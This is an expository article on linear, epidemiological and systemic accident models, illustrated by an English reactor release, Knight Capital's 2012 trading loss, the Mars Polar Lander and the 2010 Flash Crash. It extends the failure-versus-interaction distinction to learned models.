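# Systemic accident models and AI failures that arise from interacting components

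## Three kinds of accident model

An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen. Investigators rely on one, often without noticing, when they choose which facts to collect after an accident, how far back to trace its causes and what to change. Engineers use the same models to decide which dangers to look for in a design. The models fall into three broad families: linear, epidemiological and systemic. *Accident Analysis Models and Methods* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) credits this division to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and his co-author Goteman in 2004.

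An accident at a chemical plant in England shows why one family of accident models was not enough. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of water into a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the air.

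Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) retells the case from a 1982 account by Trevor Kletz and points out that every component, including the software, had worked as specified. Testing each component after the release would therefore have found no fault.

### Linear models: dominoes, root causes and fault trees

In a linear model, an accident is the last event in a sequence in which each event causes the next. The best-known image of this is the row of five falling dominoes that Heinrich, an American specialist in workplace injuries, described in 1931. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) lists the dominoes as social environment and ancestry, the fault of the person, the unsafe act or condition, the accident, and the injury. Removing any one domino stops the sequence. Most of the dominoes concern the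 worker, which suited the factories Heinrich had in mind.

Root-cause analysis traces the chain of events backwards from the loss. The investigator keeps asking why until she reaches an event that seems to have set off the rest. On this view, removing that event will prevent the accident from recurring. The approach works well for a burst tank or a snapped cable, as Leveson, a persistent critic of it, accepts.

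Fault trees add arithmetic. Engineers devised them in 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to Hollnagel and Speziali (2008), in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Suppose that a reactor overheats only if three things happen together: the main cooling pump stops (probability 0.01 in a given year), the standby pump does not start when needed (0.02) and the temperature alarm stays silent (0.05). The figures are invented. All three failures must occur, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate and, if they are independent of each other, multiplies:

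0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00001

That is one overheating in 100,000 years. If either of two failures alone would be enough, the analyst uses an OR gate and, if the probabilities are small, adds them. The result helps in deciding how to spend money. For example, a second, independent alarm as good as the first would cut the rate twentyfold, to one overheating in two million years.

If every part were perfect, the three probabilities and their product would be zero, yet the English reactor would still have overheated on the same day, because no term in the calculation represents anything that happened there. The missing term could be large. For example, a plant might run 500 batches a year (the figures are again invented), each with a ten-minute window when the catalyst is in and the cooling is still low. These windows total 5,000 minutes, a little under 1% of the year. If ten fault signals a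 year arrive at random moments, the chance that at least one lands in a window is about 9% a year, some 9,000 times the figure from the tree.

An analyst who had already thought of this coincidence could draw it, with an AND gate between "catalyst just added" and "fault signal arrives". But neither event is a failure, so an analyst who works from a list of parts and the ways each can break has no reason to include them. Hollnagel (2007), in *Modelling of failures*, says the method assumes that each element either works or fails, that each has its own failure probability, that the order of events is fixed, and that the elements do not interact. The method is poorly suited to software. Leveson complains that many fault trees have a box labelled "Software Fails", although in most accidents that involve software the program did what its engineers intended.

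Another weakness of linear models is that someone has to decide where the chain starts and what links its events. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot had asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach, then typed only R into the flight computer. R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of the step from the request to the keystroke, including the pilot's haste, a chart whose identifiers did not match those in the computer, gaps in the airline's training and the lack of any international standard for navigation databases. Each one fully accounts for the sequence, so the choice among them may depend more on the investigator than on the crash. Hollnagel and Speziali call the general problem What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find.

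### Epidemiological models: holes in the defences

According to Underwood and Waterson, major industrial accidents had become hard to explain with linear methods by the end of the 1970s. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 was an early example, and Bhopal and Chernobyl followed. Investigators of such disasters kept finding management decisions, staffing cuts and neglected maintenance, which did not fit easily into a domino-like sequence of events. Epidemiological models account for these factors by comparing them to pathogens in a body. A weakness can lie dormant in an organisation and do harm only when something else triggers it.

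The best known of these is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason proposed in 1990. An organisation protects itself with several layers of defence, including training, procedures, alarms and checks by a second person. In the model, each layer is a slice of cheese with holes. Some holes are active failures, meaning errors and violations by front-line staff. Others are latent conditions, such as poor equipment design, understaffing or a gap in the training programme. The holes open, close and shift over time. A hazard passes through every slice when the holes line up, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) stresses the part that chance plays in this.

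The Swiss cheese model's advance on the fault tree is easiest to see where multiplying failure probabilities gives the wrong answer. Wong and Pawlicki consider clinics that treat cancer with radiation, where a physicist checks each treatment plan, and ask what a second physicist's check would add. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a checker misses a given error 5% of the time on an ordinary day and 40% of the time on an overloaded one, and that one day in ten is overloaded. A single checker then misses 8.5% of errors on average. An analyst who treats the two checks as independent squares that figure and expects 0.7% of errors to get past both. The true figure is 1.8%, about two and a half times as many, because both physicists are short of time on the same days. In the model's terms, the overload is a latent condition that opens holes in two slices at once.

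The usual advice based on this model is therefore to close the holes in existing defences, add more layers of defence, and above all repair latent conditions, since one flaw in a training programme can cause many different mistakes on the ward.

But adding slices has its own dangers. When a backup check catches an error, people seldom notice that the primary check missed it, so the primary check can deteriorate for years. The extra layers can also cause problems directly. Leveson cites the flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software in case one was wrong. Every software problem found in the tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, and none came from the much simpler control software.

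Researchers disagree about how far the Swiss cheese model differs from other kinds of accident model. Wong and Pawlicki class it with the dominoes as a chain-of-event model. Slater (2025), in *The Full Set*, dates the turn to systems thinking from it. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, defends it against its critics by arguing that it has systemic features. Underwood and Waterson call the boundary subtle and note that Reason's 1997 version no longer requires an active failure, since long-standing latent conditions were enough to cause the King's Cross fire and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. One workable distinction is that defences in a systemic model act on each other and on the hazard, while each defence in the Swiss cheese model only stops the hazard or lets it through.

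### Systemic models: safety as a property of the whole

Systemic models start from the idea of emergence. A property is emergent if it arises from how parts act on each other and cannot be found by examining the parts one at a time. In Leveson's example, an engineer can test a valve alone and state its reliability, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. The engineer cannot state the valve's safety this way, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and deadly in another. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Leveson uses the term "component interaction accidents" for losses like the one at the English reactor, where every part met its specification and the harm came from how the parts acted on each other. *System Safety and Artificial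 Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the same point to machine learning, where a model that performs well is not sufficient for safety and not always necessary.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow used two dimensions to identify which systems are prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. The signs that Hollnagel and Speziali list are instruments that show a condition only indirectly, equipment packed close together, components that share a connection although they are not adjacent in the production sequence, and unintended feedback loops. The second dimension is tight coupling, which means that one part's output becomes another's input with little slack or time to intervene. A tightly coupled process cannot be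 delayed, has a fixed order of steps and only one way to reach the goal, and has no buffers except those the designers put in.

An assembly line is low on both dimensions. A nuclear power plant, Perrow's main example, is high on both, and he argued that accidents in such a system are bound to happen however careful the staff are. He called these normal accidents. The English reactor fits the description on a small scale. One line in a program's requirements had connected a gearbox to a condenser, and once the catalyst was in, the reaction could not be paused while someone worked out the connection. But Perrow mostly had in mind small failures that spread and combine, so his category only partly overlaps with Leveson's.

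Later researchers turned the systemic idea into working methods. Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) adds the idea of control. In this model, an accident happens when the people, programs and institutions that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so. Hollnagel's FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) adds variability, describing how small, ordinary variations in how several functions run can reinforce each other and produce an outcome far outside the normal range.

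### Feedback loops and loop gain

Much of what chain-of-events models describe badly involves feedback. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input, either directly or through other systems. Wong and Pawlicki describe an example in a clinic. A flawed procedure leads staff to act unsafely, the staff under-report these acts, the managers who wrote the procedure hear of no problem, and the procedure stays the same. An investigator will not find a first event in this loop.

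A single number, the loop gain, describes the simplest loops. It is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. If x(t) is the size of the disturbance after t rounds and g is the gain, then

x(t+1) = g · x(t), and so x(t) = gᵗ · x(0).

Start two loops with a disturbance of 100, one with a gain of 0.9 and the other with a gain of 1.1:

| Round | g = 0.9 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
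| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 110 |
| 2 | 81 | 121 |
| 5 | 59 | 161 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 |

After one round the difference would be easy to overlook. After ten, one disturbance has shrunk to about a third of its original size and the other has grown to more than two and a half times it. By round 50 the figures are 0.5 and roughly 11,700. If each round also reverses the direction of the disturbance, as when a controller over-corrects, g is negative, and with a gain below −1 the system swings back and forth more and more widely. In real loops the gain eventually changes because a supply runs out, a limit takes effect or someone shuts the system down, and much of safety design involves deciding which of these happens first.

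Loop gain is a property of the whole loop, not of any single component. Suppose a loop has two components. The first passes on 1.25 units for every unit it receives, and the second passes on 0.72. The loop gain is the product, 0.90, so disturbances die out. Replacing the second component with one that passes on 0.88 raises the loop gain to 1.10. If the specification for the second component allows anything up to 0.9, both versions pass inspection, even though the replacement makes the loop unstable.

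Chemical reactions that give off heat contain a loop of this kind, since heat speeds the reaction and a faster reaction gives off more heat. Cooling limits this feedback. When the computer at the English plant froze its controls, the cooling stayed at a rate too low for the catalyst already in the vessel.

### Three questions to put to an accident

The families are easiest to compare on a single case, here the reactor. The following is roughly what an investigator using each one would name as the cause, what she would miss, and what remedy she would propose.

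| Family | Cause | What the analysis misses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The low oil level, or a programmer's error | Low oil was harmless in itself, and the program met its requirements | Check the oil more often; test the program again |
| Epidemiological | A latent flaw: the rule to freeze all controls on any fault, which no reviewer had caught | The rule was itself a defence, and it worked as written | Review requirements better; add an independent temperature cut-out |
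| Systemic | Nothing in the control system tied the cooling to the catalyst already in the reactor | How probable the coincidence was | Bring the cooling up before any catalyst enters; make the response to a fault depend on the state of the reaction |

The epidemiological remedy is sensible. An independent cut-out might well have saved this batch, but the freeze rule would have stayed in place, and some other coincidence could have made it dangerous again. The systemic remedy removes the dangerous combination itself. It takes more work to find because the investigator has to understand the whole process, and Hollnagel concedes that "the whole" has no natural boundary. Hollnagel and Speziali do not recommend the effort for every event, and they observe that simpler methods suit most incidents even in the nuclear industry.

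Systemic models also differ in the remedies they propose. Leveson wants designers to identify the constraints that keep a system safe and enforce them at every level, from the valve to the regulator. Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, doubts that safety can depend so heavily on constraints. No one can write complete instructions for a system that changes faster than anyone can describe it, so the people who run it must improvise, and the same improvisation produces both successes and failures. Hollnagel would have them watch for variations that are starting to combine and damp those. The reactor's computer could not improvise, whereas a human operator at the same panel might have broken the rule and turned up the water. Leveson notes that operators often avert accidents in this way, and that whether they are praised or punished depends on the outcome.

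## Failed parts and failed interactions: Knight Capital and Mars Polar Lander

At the English reactor, every part met its specification. In other losses, investigators have found it harder to say whether a part failed, and the answer determines whether better parts would have helped. Software was central to two such losses, at Knight Capital in 2012 and on the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The first is an example of a failed part and the second of a failed interaction, though the distinction is less clear than it first appears.

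### Knight Capital: the server that kept its old code

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trades made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router ran out of control for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

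SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, nine years before the failure, but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to another place in the router, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

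In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians began copying the code to the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time. One technician missed a server, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

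From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send that information to the router. The 212 parent orders resulted in 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

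One attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but Power Peg was still on those servers, so flagged orders now triggered it there too. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. Staff had to watch the positions on a screen that lagged in heavy trading and did not show the limits or raise alarms.

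This was a component failure, because the eighth server was supposed to run the new code and did not. The loss would not have happened with the right code on that server, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the copying could have averted it. A test of Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the missing count.

The failed repair looks more like a failed interaction. It returned seven servers to software that had run without trouble until a few days earlier, and the harm came from combining that software with a flag whose meaning had changed. If Knight had used a new flag, Power Peg would have stayed inactive. But a defective part was still central, because Power Peg would have stopped by itself if it had still been able to count.

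A better part would have prevented the loss, but it would have fixed only that one defect. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally left test data in a live system. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. In October 2013, the SEC announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty on a charge of inadequate safeguards. For example, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. Such a control could have caught a runaway router whatever the cause.

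In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) treat Knight as one firm's failure that spread to others, unlike the 2010 crash, which arose among many firms' programs. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%. Min and Borch recommend stricter reliability practices inside trading firms, but they warn that these practices can make the market less stable in some conditions.

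### Mars Polar Lander: a false signal that stayed in memory

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting as planned before entering the atmosphere, and controllers never heard from it again. The lander was not designed to transmit during the descent, so investigators had to infer the cause of the loss from tests on the ground. A board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, concluded in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the engines had probably shut down too early. The board had little doubt about this, although it could not rule out other causes. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concluded that early shutdown was almost certain if the lander reached its final powered descent.

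JPL reconstructed the sequence from the software:

1. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander still on its parachute, the three legs unfold. Each has a magnetic sensor that should detect contact with the ground. The jolt of unfolding produces a false signal, typically lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. The software reads each sensor every 10 milliseconds. If a sensor gives two "touchdown" readings in a row, the software stores the value "true" for that leg.
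3. The leg settles and its sensor correctly reads "no touchdown" again. The stored value remains "true", because no line of code resets it.
4. At 40 metres the software checks the sensors and disqualifies any that reads "touchdown" at that moment, since the lander is still in the air. All three pass.
5. The software can now act on a touchdown. It finds the stored value "true" and cuts the engines.

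The lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. It would then have fallen the last 40 metres under Martian gravity and hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second, instead of the planned 2.4.

A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two readings in a row, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never does. For lengths in between, the result depends on timing, and a signal of 16 milliseconds would produce two readings about six times in ten. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a sister craft, built for a 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. Each time, at least one leg gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or more, and a signal from one leg was enough.

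More reliable parts would not have saved the lander. The sensors behaved as such sensors normally do, and a more reliable computer would have carried out the same five steps. Extra sensors would have increased the danger, because a signal from any single leg could stop the engines. The designers chose this rule because thrust that continued for more than 50 milliseconds after contact could tip the lander over. If each sensor had, for example, an independent 50% chance of registering a false touchdown, the engines would shut down early 50% of the time with one sensor and 87.5% of the time with three.

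The software handled a broken sensor better than a working one. When testers simulated a sensor stuck permanently on "touchdown", the software correctly marked it as failed and ignored it. But a sensor that briefly gave a false signal and then recovered passed the same check.

The 2001 project later fixed the fault by adding one line of code to reset the stored value. To see the need for that line, someone had to consider the legs, sensors and software together. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signal, but two weeks later the software team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. A test of the whole spacecraft in June 1998 might have exposed the problem, but technicians had followed an incorrect drawing and wired the sensors wrongly. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test. The problem was discovered when an engineer testing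 the 2001 craft pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines cut out.

Before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL specialists had also drawn up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor's description of the software and its tests satisfied them, but they lacked an accurate account of how the software would respond to such a signal.

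### Where the specification stops

Leveson uses the lander as a standard example of an accident in which nothing failed, since the legs and the software both met their requirements. But the investigation board's chairman, Casani (2000), told Congress in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* that the software "was not properly implemented". NASA's assessment team agreed with Leveson that there was no software requirement to clear false signals, but it gave inadequate software design and testing as the underlying cause.

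The disagreement arises because two documents set different requirements. The project's system requirements barred the software from using touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. Engineers left out that one sentence when they carried the touchdown requirements over into the flight software specification. The loss was a component interaction accident if the program is judged by the software specification, which it met, but a component failure, like Knight's, if it is judged by the system requirements, which it violated.

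Leveson's own definition allows both readings. Under it, a part fails when it does not perform its intended function, and its requirements define that function. Casani judged failure by what the designers had intended, while Leveson judged it by what the specification required.

The two losses also began with similar slips. A Knight technician missed one of eight servers when copying a program, and a Mars Polar Lander engineer missed one sentence when copying requirements. If the people who write specifications count as parts, the lander had a failed part too. But almost every accident would then have a failed part, because someone could always have written a better requirement, and hardly any would count as component interaction accidents.

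The distinction still matters because the two mistakes called for different checks. Comparing Knight's eighth server with its specification would have revealed the mismatch. The lander's software matched its specification, and testers took their test cases from that specification, so more tests of the same kind would have kept passing. To find the lander's error, someone had to compare the software specification with the system requirements, or compare both with the way real legs behaved.

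Leveson's later paper, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), makes the stronger claim that software does not fail unless the hardware under it fails. Knight fits this claim poorly, because Power Peg was supposed to stop when an order was complete but no longer did, and its developers had not meant it to be running at all.

### Parts that nobody specified in full

A learned model, such as an image classifier or a language model, gets its behaviour from training on examples. Its developers choose the examples, decide what the training should reward and test the result. They may also write down how they want the model to behave. None of this specifies the correct output for every input, whereas the lander's specification told programmers what to do with two readings in a row. Leveson points out that without stated or assumed requirements there can be no failure, because any behaviour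 is acceptable.

One could conclude that the distinction between component failures and interaction accidents does not hold for models, because the classification would depend on the investigator's choice of convention. A model with no specification cannot fail, so every loss that involves it is an interaction accident by default. If the specification is "give the right answer", every loss that starts with a wrong answer is a component failure. Specifying an average accuracy does not settle the matter, because a model that must be right 98% of the time can meet that requirement and still give the wrong answer that starts a loss.

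One could also conclude the opposite, that the distinction between failed parts and failed interactions matters more for learned models, because people are quick to treat every error as a reason to improve the model. Suppose a hospital uses a model to mark urgent referral letters and requires it to miss no more than 2% of them. The model misses 40 of the 2,000 urgent letters a year, but a clerk who skims the unmarked letters catches 36 of these, so four patients wait too long. The hospital then installs a scheduling program that files unmarked letters automatically, exactly as specified, without the clerk's check, and 40 patients wait too long. Retraining the model to halve its error rate would still leave 20 patients waiting, five times as many as before the program was installed. Bringing back the clerk would reduce the number to four, even with the old model.

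The second conclusion is more convincing. The model's errors, like the signals from the lander's legs, were normal and known in advance, and the harm depended on how the next part handled them. A better model would have helped somewhat, though, whereas better sensors of the same kind would not have helped the lander. A learned model seldom comes with a specification that can settle a case, which supports the argument for collapse. But an investigator can still find out what acceptance threshold the hospital set and what the designers of the scheduling program assumed about unmarked letters. Hazard analysis for AI systems includes writing down such assumptions before a loss.

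### A rule for sorting cases

A loss is a component failure if a part departed from its specification and the loss would not have happened had that part conformed and everything else stayed the same. The specification used for this test should be the one the part's builders and testers were using before the loss, because one written afterwards will nearly always show a fault.

If every part met its requirements and the harm came from their interaction, the loss was a component interaction accident. This is still true if a part deviated from its requirements in a way that didn't affect the outcome. The investigator should then look for the missing requirement and for the people who could have noticed the gap. For the lander, that means checking the system requirements, one level up, which still contained the sentence missing from the software requirements.

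For a learned model, the acceptance threshold and the documented uses take the place of the specification. If the developers set no threshold and documented no uses, the loss can't be classed as a failed part or a failed interaction until someone establishes what the rest of the system relied on the model to do.

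## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered in little more than half an hour. Min and Borch put the fall in market value at $1 trillion, most of it in under five minutes. No economic news explained either the fall or the recovery. Researchers still dispute where the failure started, whereas Knight Capital's much smaller failure two years later began with one server at one firm. Most of the trading programs involved in the 2010 crash seem to have worked as their owners designed them to.

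### Futures, order books and liquidity

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The E-mini traded only on the electronic system of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and one contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, since it gains on the futures if the shares fall.

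The exchange keeps an order book, which lists unmatched offers to buy and sell. A market is liquid if traders can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much, which depends on how many orders are waiting near the current price. Market makers supply many of those orders. They buy from people who want to sell immediately, sell to people who want to buy, and keep the small difference between the two prices. They avoid holding much for long, because the price may move against them. High-frequency traders also hold little for long, and they use programs that react in thousandths of a second or less. Nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep buying when prices fell.

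### From 2:32 to 3:08

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the SEC investigated the crash jointly. Their findings, published in September 2010 as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, are still the standard account. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reproduce its timeline in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* and add an analysis of the trading records.

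Traders were already nervous about Europe that day, and liquidity was thinning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

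- **2:32 to 2:45.** The program sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders and other short-term traders bought some of them. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They bought E-minis and sold the matching shares in New York, which spread the selling to the stock market.
- **Just before the low.** In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them back and forth among themselves. They ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.
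- **2:45:28.** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained in the book, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed, and E-mini prices steadied and began to rise.
- **2:40 to 3:00.** Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.
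- **3:08.** The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price.

Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $41.01 at 2:40. Minutes later, according to Financial Planning's *Accenture CFO on Flash Crash*, 19 trades of 100 shares each went through at a penny a share. Aldrich and colleagues cite a trade in Apple shares at almost $100,000 a share. Prices like these came from "stub quotes", orders priced so far from the market price that nobody expected them to be filled. Once the ordinary buy orders had gone, an order to sell at the best available price could match a stub quote at one cent.

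### How trading volume sped up the selling

The 9% rule used volume as a measure of liquidity. Heavy trading usually means there are many willing buyers, so a seller who accounts for a fixed share of the volume remains small relative to demand. But in those 14 seconds, volume was high even though hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. High-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they added to their holdings.

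This created a feedback loop. The program's sales led to more trading, and more trading led the program to sell faster. Suppose that each contract the program sells results in m trades within a minute, counting the sale itself, and that everyone else trades B contracts a minute. If V(t) is the volume in minute t, then

V(t+1) = B + 0.09 · m · V(t).

The loop gain is 0.09m. If the first buyer keeps the contract, m is 1 and the gain is 0.09. If the contract changes hands 12 times, the gain is 1.08. With an invented B of 10,000, and a volume of 10,000 in the minute before the program starts, the program sells the following numbers of contracts:

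| Minute | m = 1 (gain 0.09) | m = 6 (gain 0.54) | m = 12 (gain 1.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,386 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,648 | 2,922 |
| 6 | 989 | 1,908 | 6,602 |

The seller's instructions are the same in all three columns, and only the other traders' behaviour differs. Once m passes about 11, selling accelerates until the order is complete or something else intervenes. Nobody can work out the real m from the trading records, because E-minis are interchangeable and a single contract can't be traced from one trader to the next.

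The actual sales fit the loop in one respect, which is that the program sold faster after the pause, when volume was heavy. Before the pause it sold about 2,600 contracts a minute, and it still had 40,000 to sell. The last sales that FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports for the firm came at 2:51, which works out at more than 6,000 a minute after the pause. But prices were rising by then. The loop explains why the program sold so fast, but the price also depended on how much other traders were willing to buy.

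Short-term traders were willing to hold few contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 between them, and slower market makers never more than 1,500. Selling 2,600 contracts a minute, the program alone would have brought both groups to those limits in about two minutes if nobody else had bought. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the price fell further.

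### Was the large seller to blame?

The two agencies' staff described the order as the trigger for a crash in an already fragile market. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said more bluntly in a statement, *Crash Cart*, that "there was no one culprit".

The day after the report came out, the exchange, CME Group, issued a statement objecting to the emphasis on the order. It called the order a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3% of E-mini volume on 6 May. The fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

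The last point agrees with the official figures, which show that 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were sold after the pause. The 5% figure is less persuasive than it looks. Some of the shortfall from 9% may come from the program's delay, since 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's if volume has doubled. A larger problem is that the fund sold without buying back, while other traders passed the same contracts back and forth, so its share of volume is a poor measure of its pressure on the price.

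Net selling is a better measure. Kirilenko and colleagues separated the accounts that finished the day with much larger or smaller positions than they had started with. During the fall, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The fund's program sold about 35,000 over the same period. Subtracting its sales leaves the group's buying and selling roughly balanced. Other traders would have behaved differently without the program, so the subtraction does not show what would have happened, but it is strong evidence that the order mattered.

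The data firm Nanex raised a different objection, arguing that the fund never sold to buyers already waiting in the order book and only posted offers for others to accept. If so, the fund was a more patient seller than the official account implies. But the finance researchers Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained the fund's trading data, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which take the best price available.

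### High-frequency traders behaved as usual

High-frequency traders were an obvious possible cause because they did so much of the trading. To test whether their behaviour had changed, Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which covered more than 15,000 accounts. They used only the three days before the crash to identify accounts that traded often but held only small positions. They classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 on a typical day, as market makers.

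The researchers then measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with current and recent price changes. This pattern changed during the fall for the market makers but showed no significant change for the high-frequency traders.

Despite that result, high-frequency traders may still have contributed to the crash, because their usual trading pattern can do harm in a thin market. On the days before the crash, they made about 34% of all sales that filled a waiting buy order. Their share was 55% for the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down, and 15% just after the tick. They were quick to sell to the last buyers at a price that was about to disappear. On an ordinary day, this costs slower traders a fraction of a cent on each dollar. When the order book is almost empty, it uses up some of the last buy orders. Kirilenko and colleagues found a similar pattern on 6 May.

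The study used data only on completed trades, so it could not detect when a trader cancelled all its buy orders and waited. Such withdrawals may have been a large part of the crash.

### Prices that came apart between markets

An investor can buy the S&P 500 in Chicago through the E-mini or in New York through SPY, a fund whose shares track the same index. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Their trades also let buyers in one market absorb sales in the other.

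Menkveld and Yueshen argue in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that this link broke. Yueshen's summary for INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, reports that prices for the same stocks stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash. At the widest point, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY. The gap persisted even though trading on it offered a nearly riskless profit.

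A seller in Chicago then had to rely on buyers in Chicago. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of its order. They also found that the fund's continued selling after the pause held the E-mini down while SPY recovered faster. So the contracts the fund sold as prices rose still had an effect, although the CME cited them in the fund's defence.

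This explanation seems to conflict with the official one, in which arbitrageurs carried the selling from Chicago to New York. Kirilenko and colleagues likewise found that traders who were probably arbitrageurs absorbed most of the imbalance. Both accounts could be true if arbitrage worked at first and then failed. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and the order of events is hard to establish because everything happened within a few minutes. Arbitrageurs may have stopped because prices had already become too erratic to trust.

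### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport in London, of contributing to the crash. They alleged that he was spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. According to CFTC (2015), his program ran for more than two hours before the crash and put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price.

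Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Fortune, *'Flash Crash' Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016). He admitted defrauding the futures markets over five years, and the fraud earned him $12.8 million (Simmons & Simmons, *Navinder Sarao pleads guilty to spoofing and wire fraud*, 2016).

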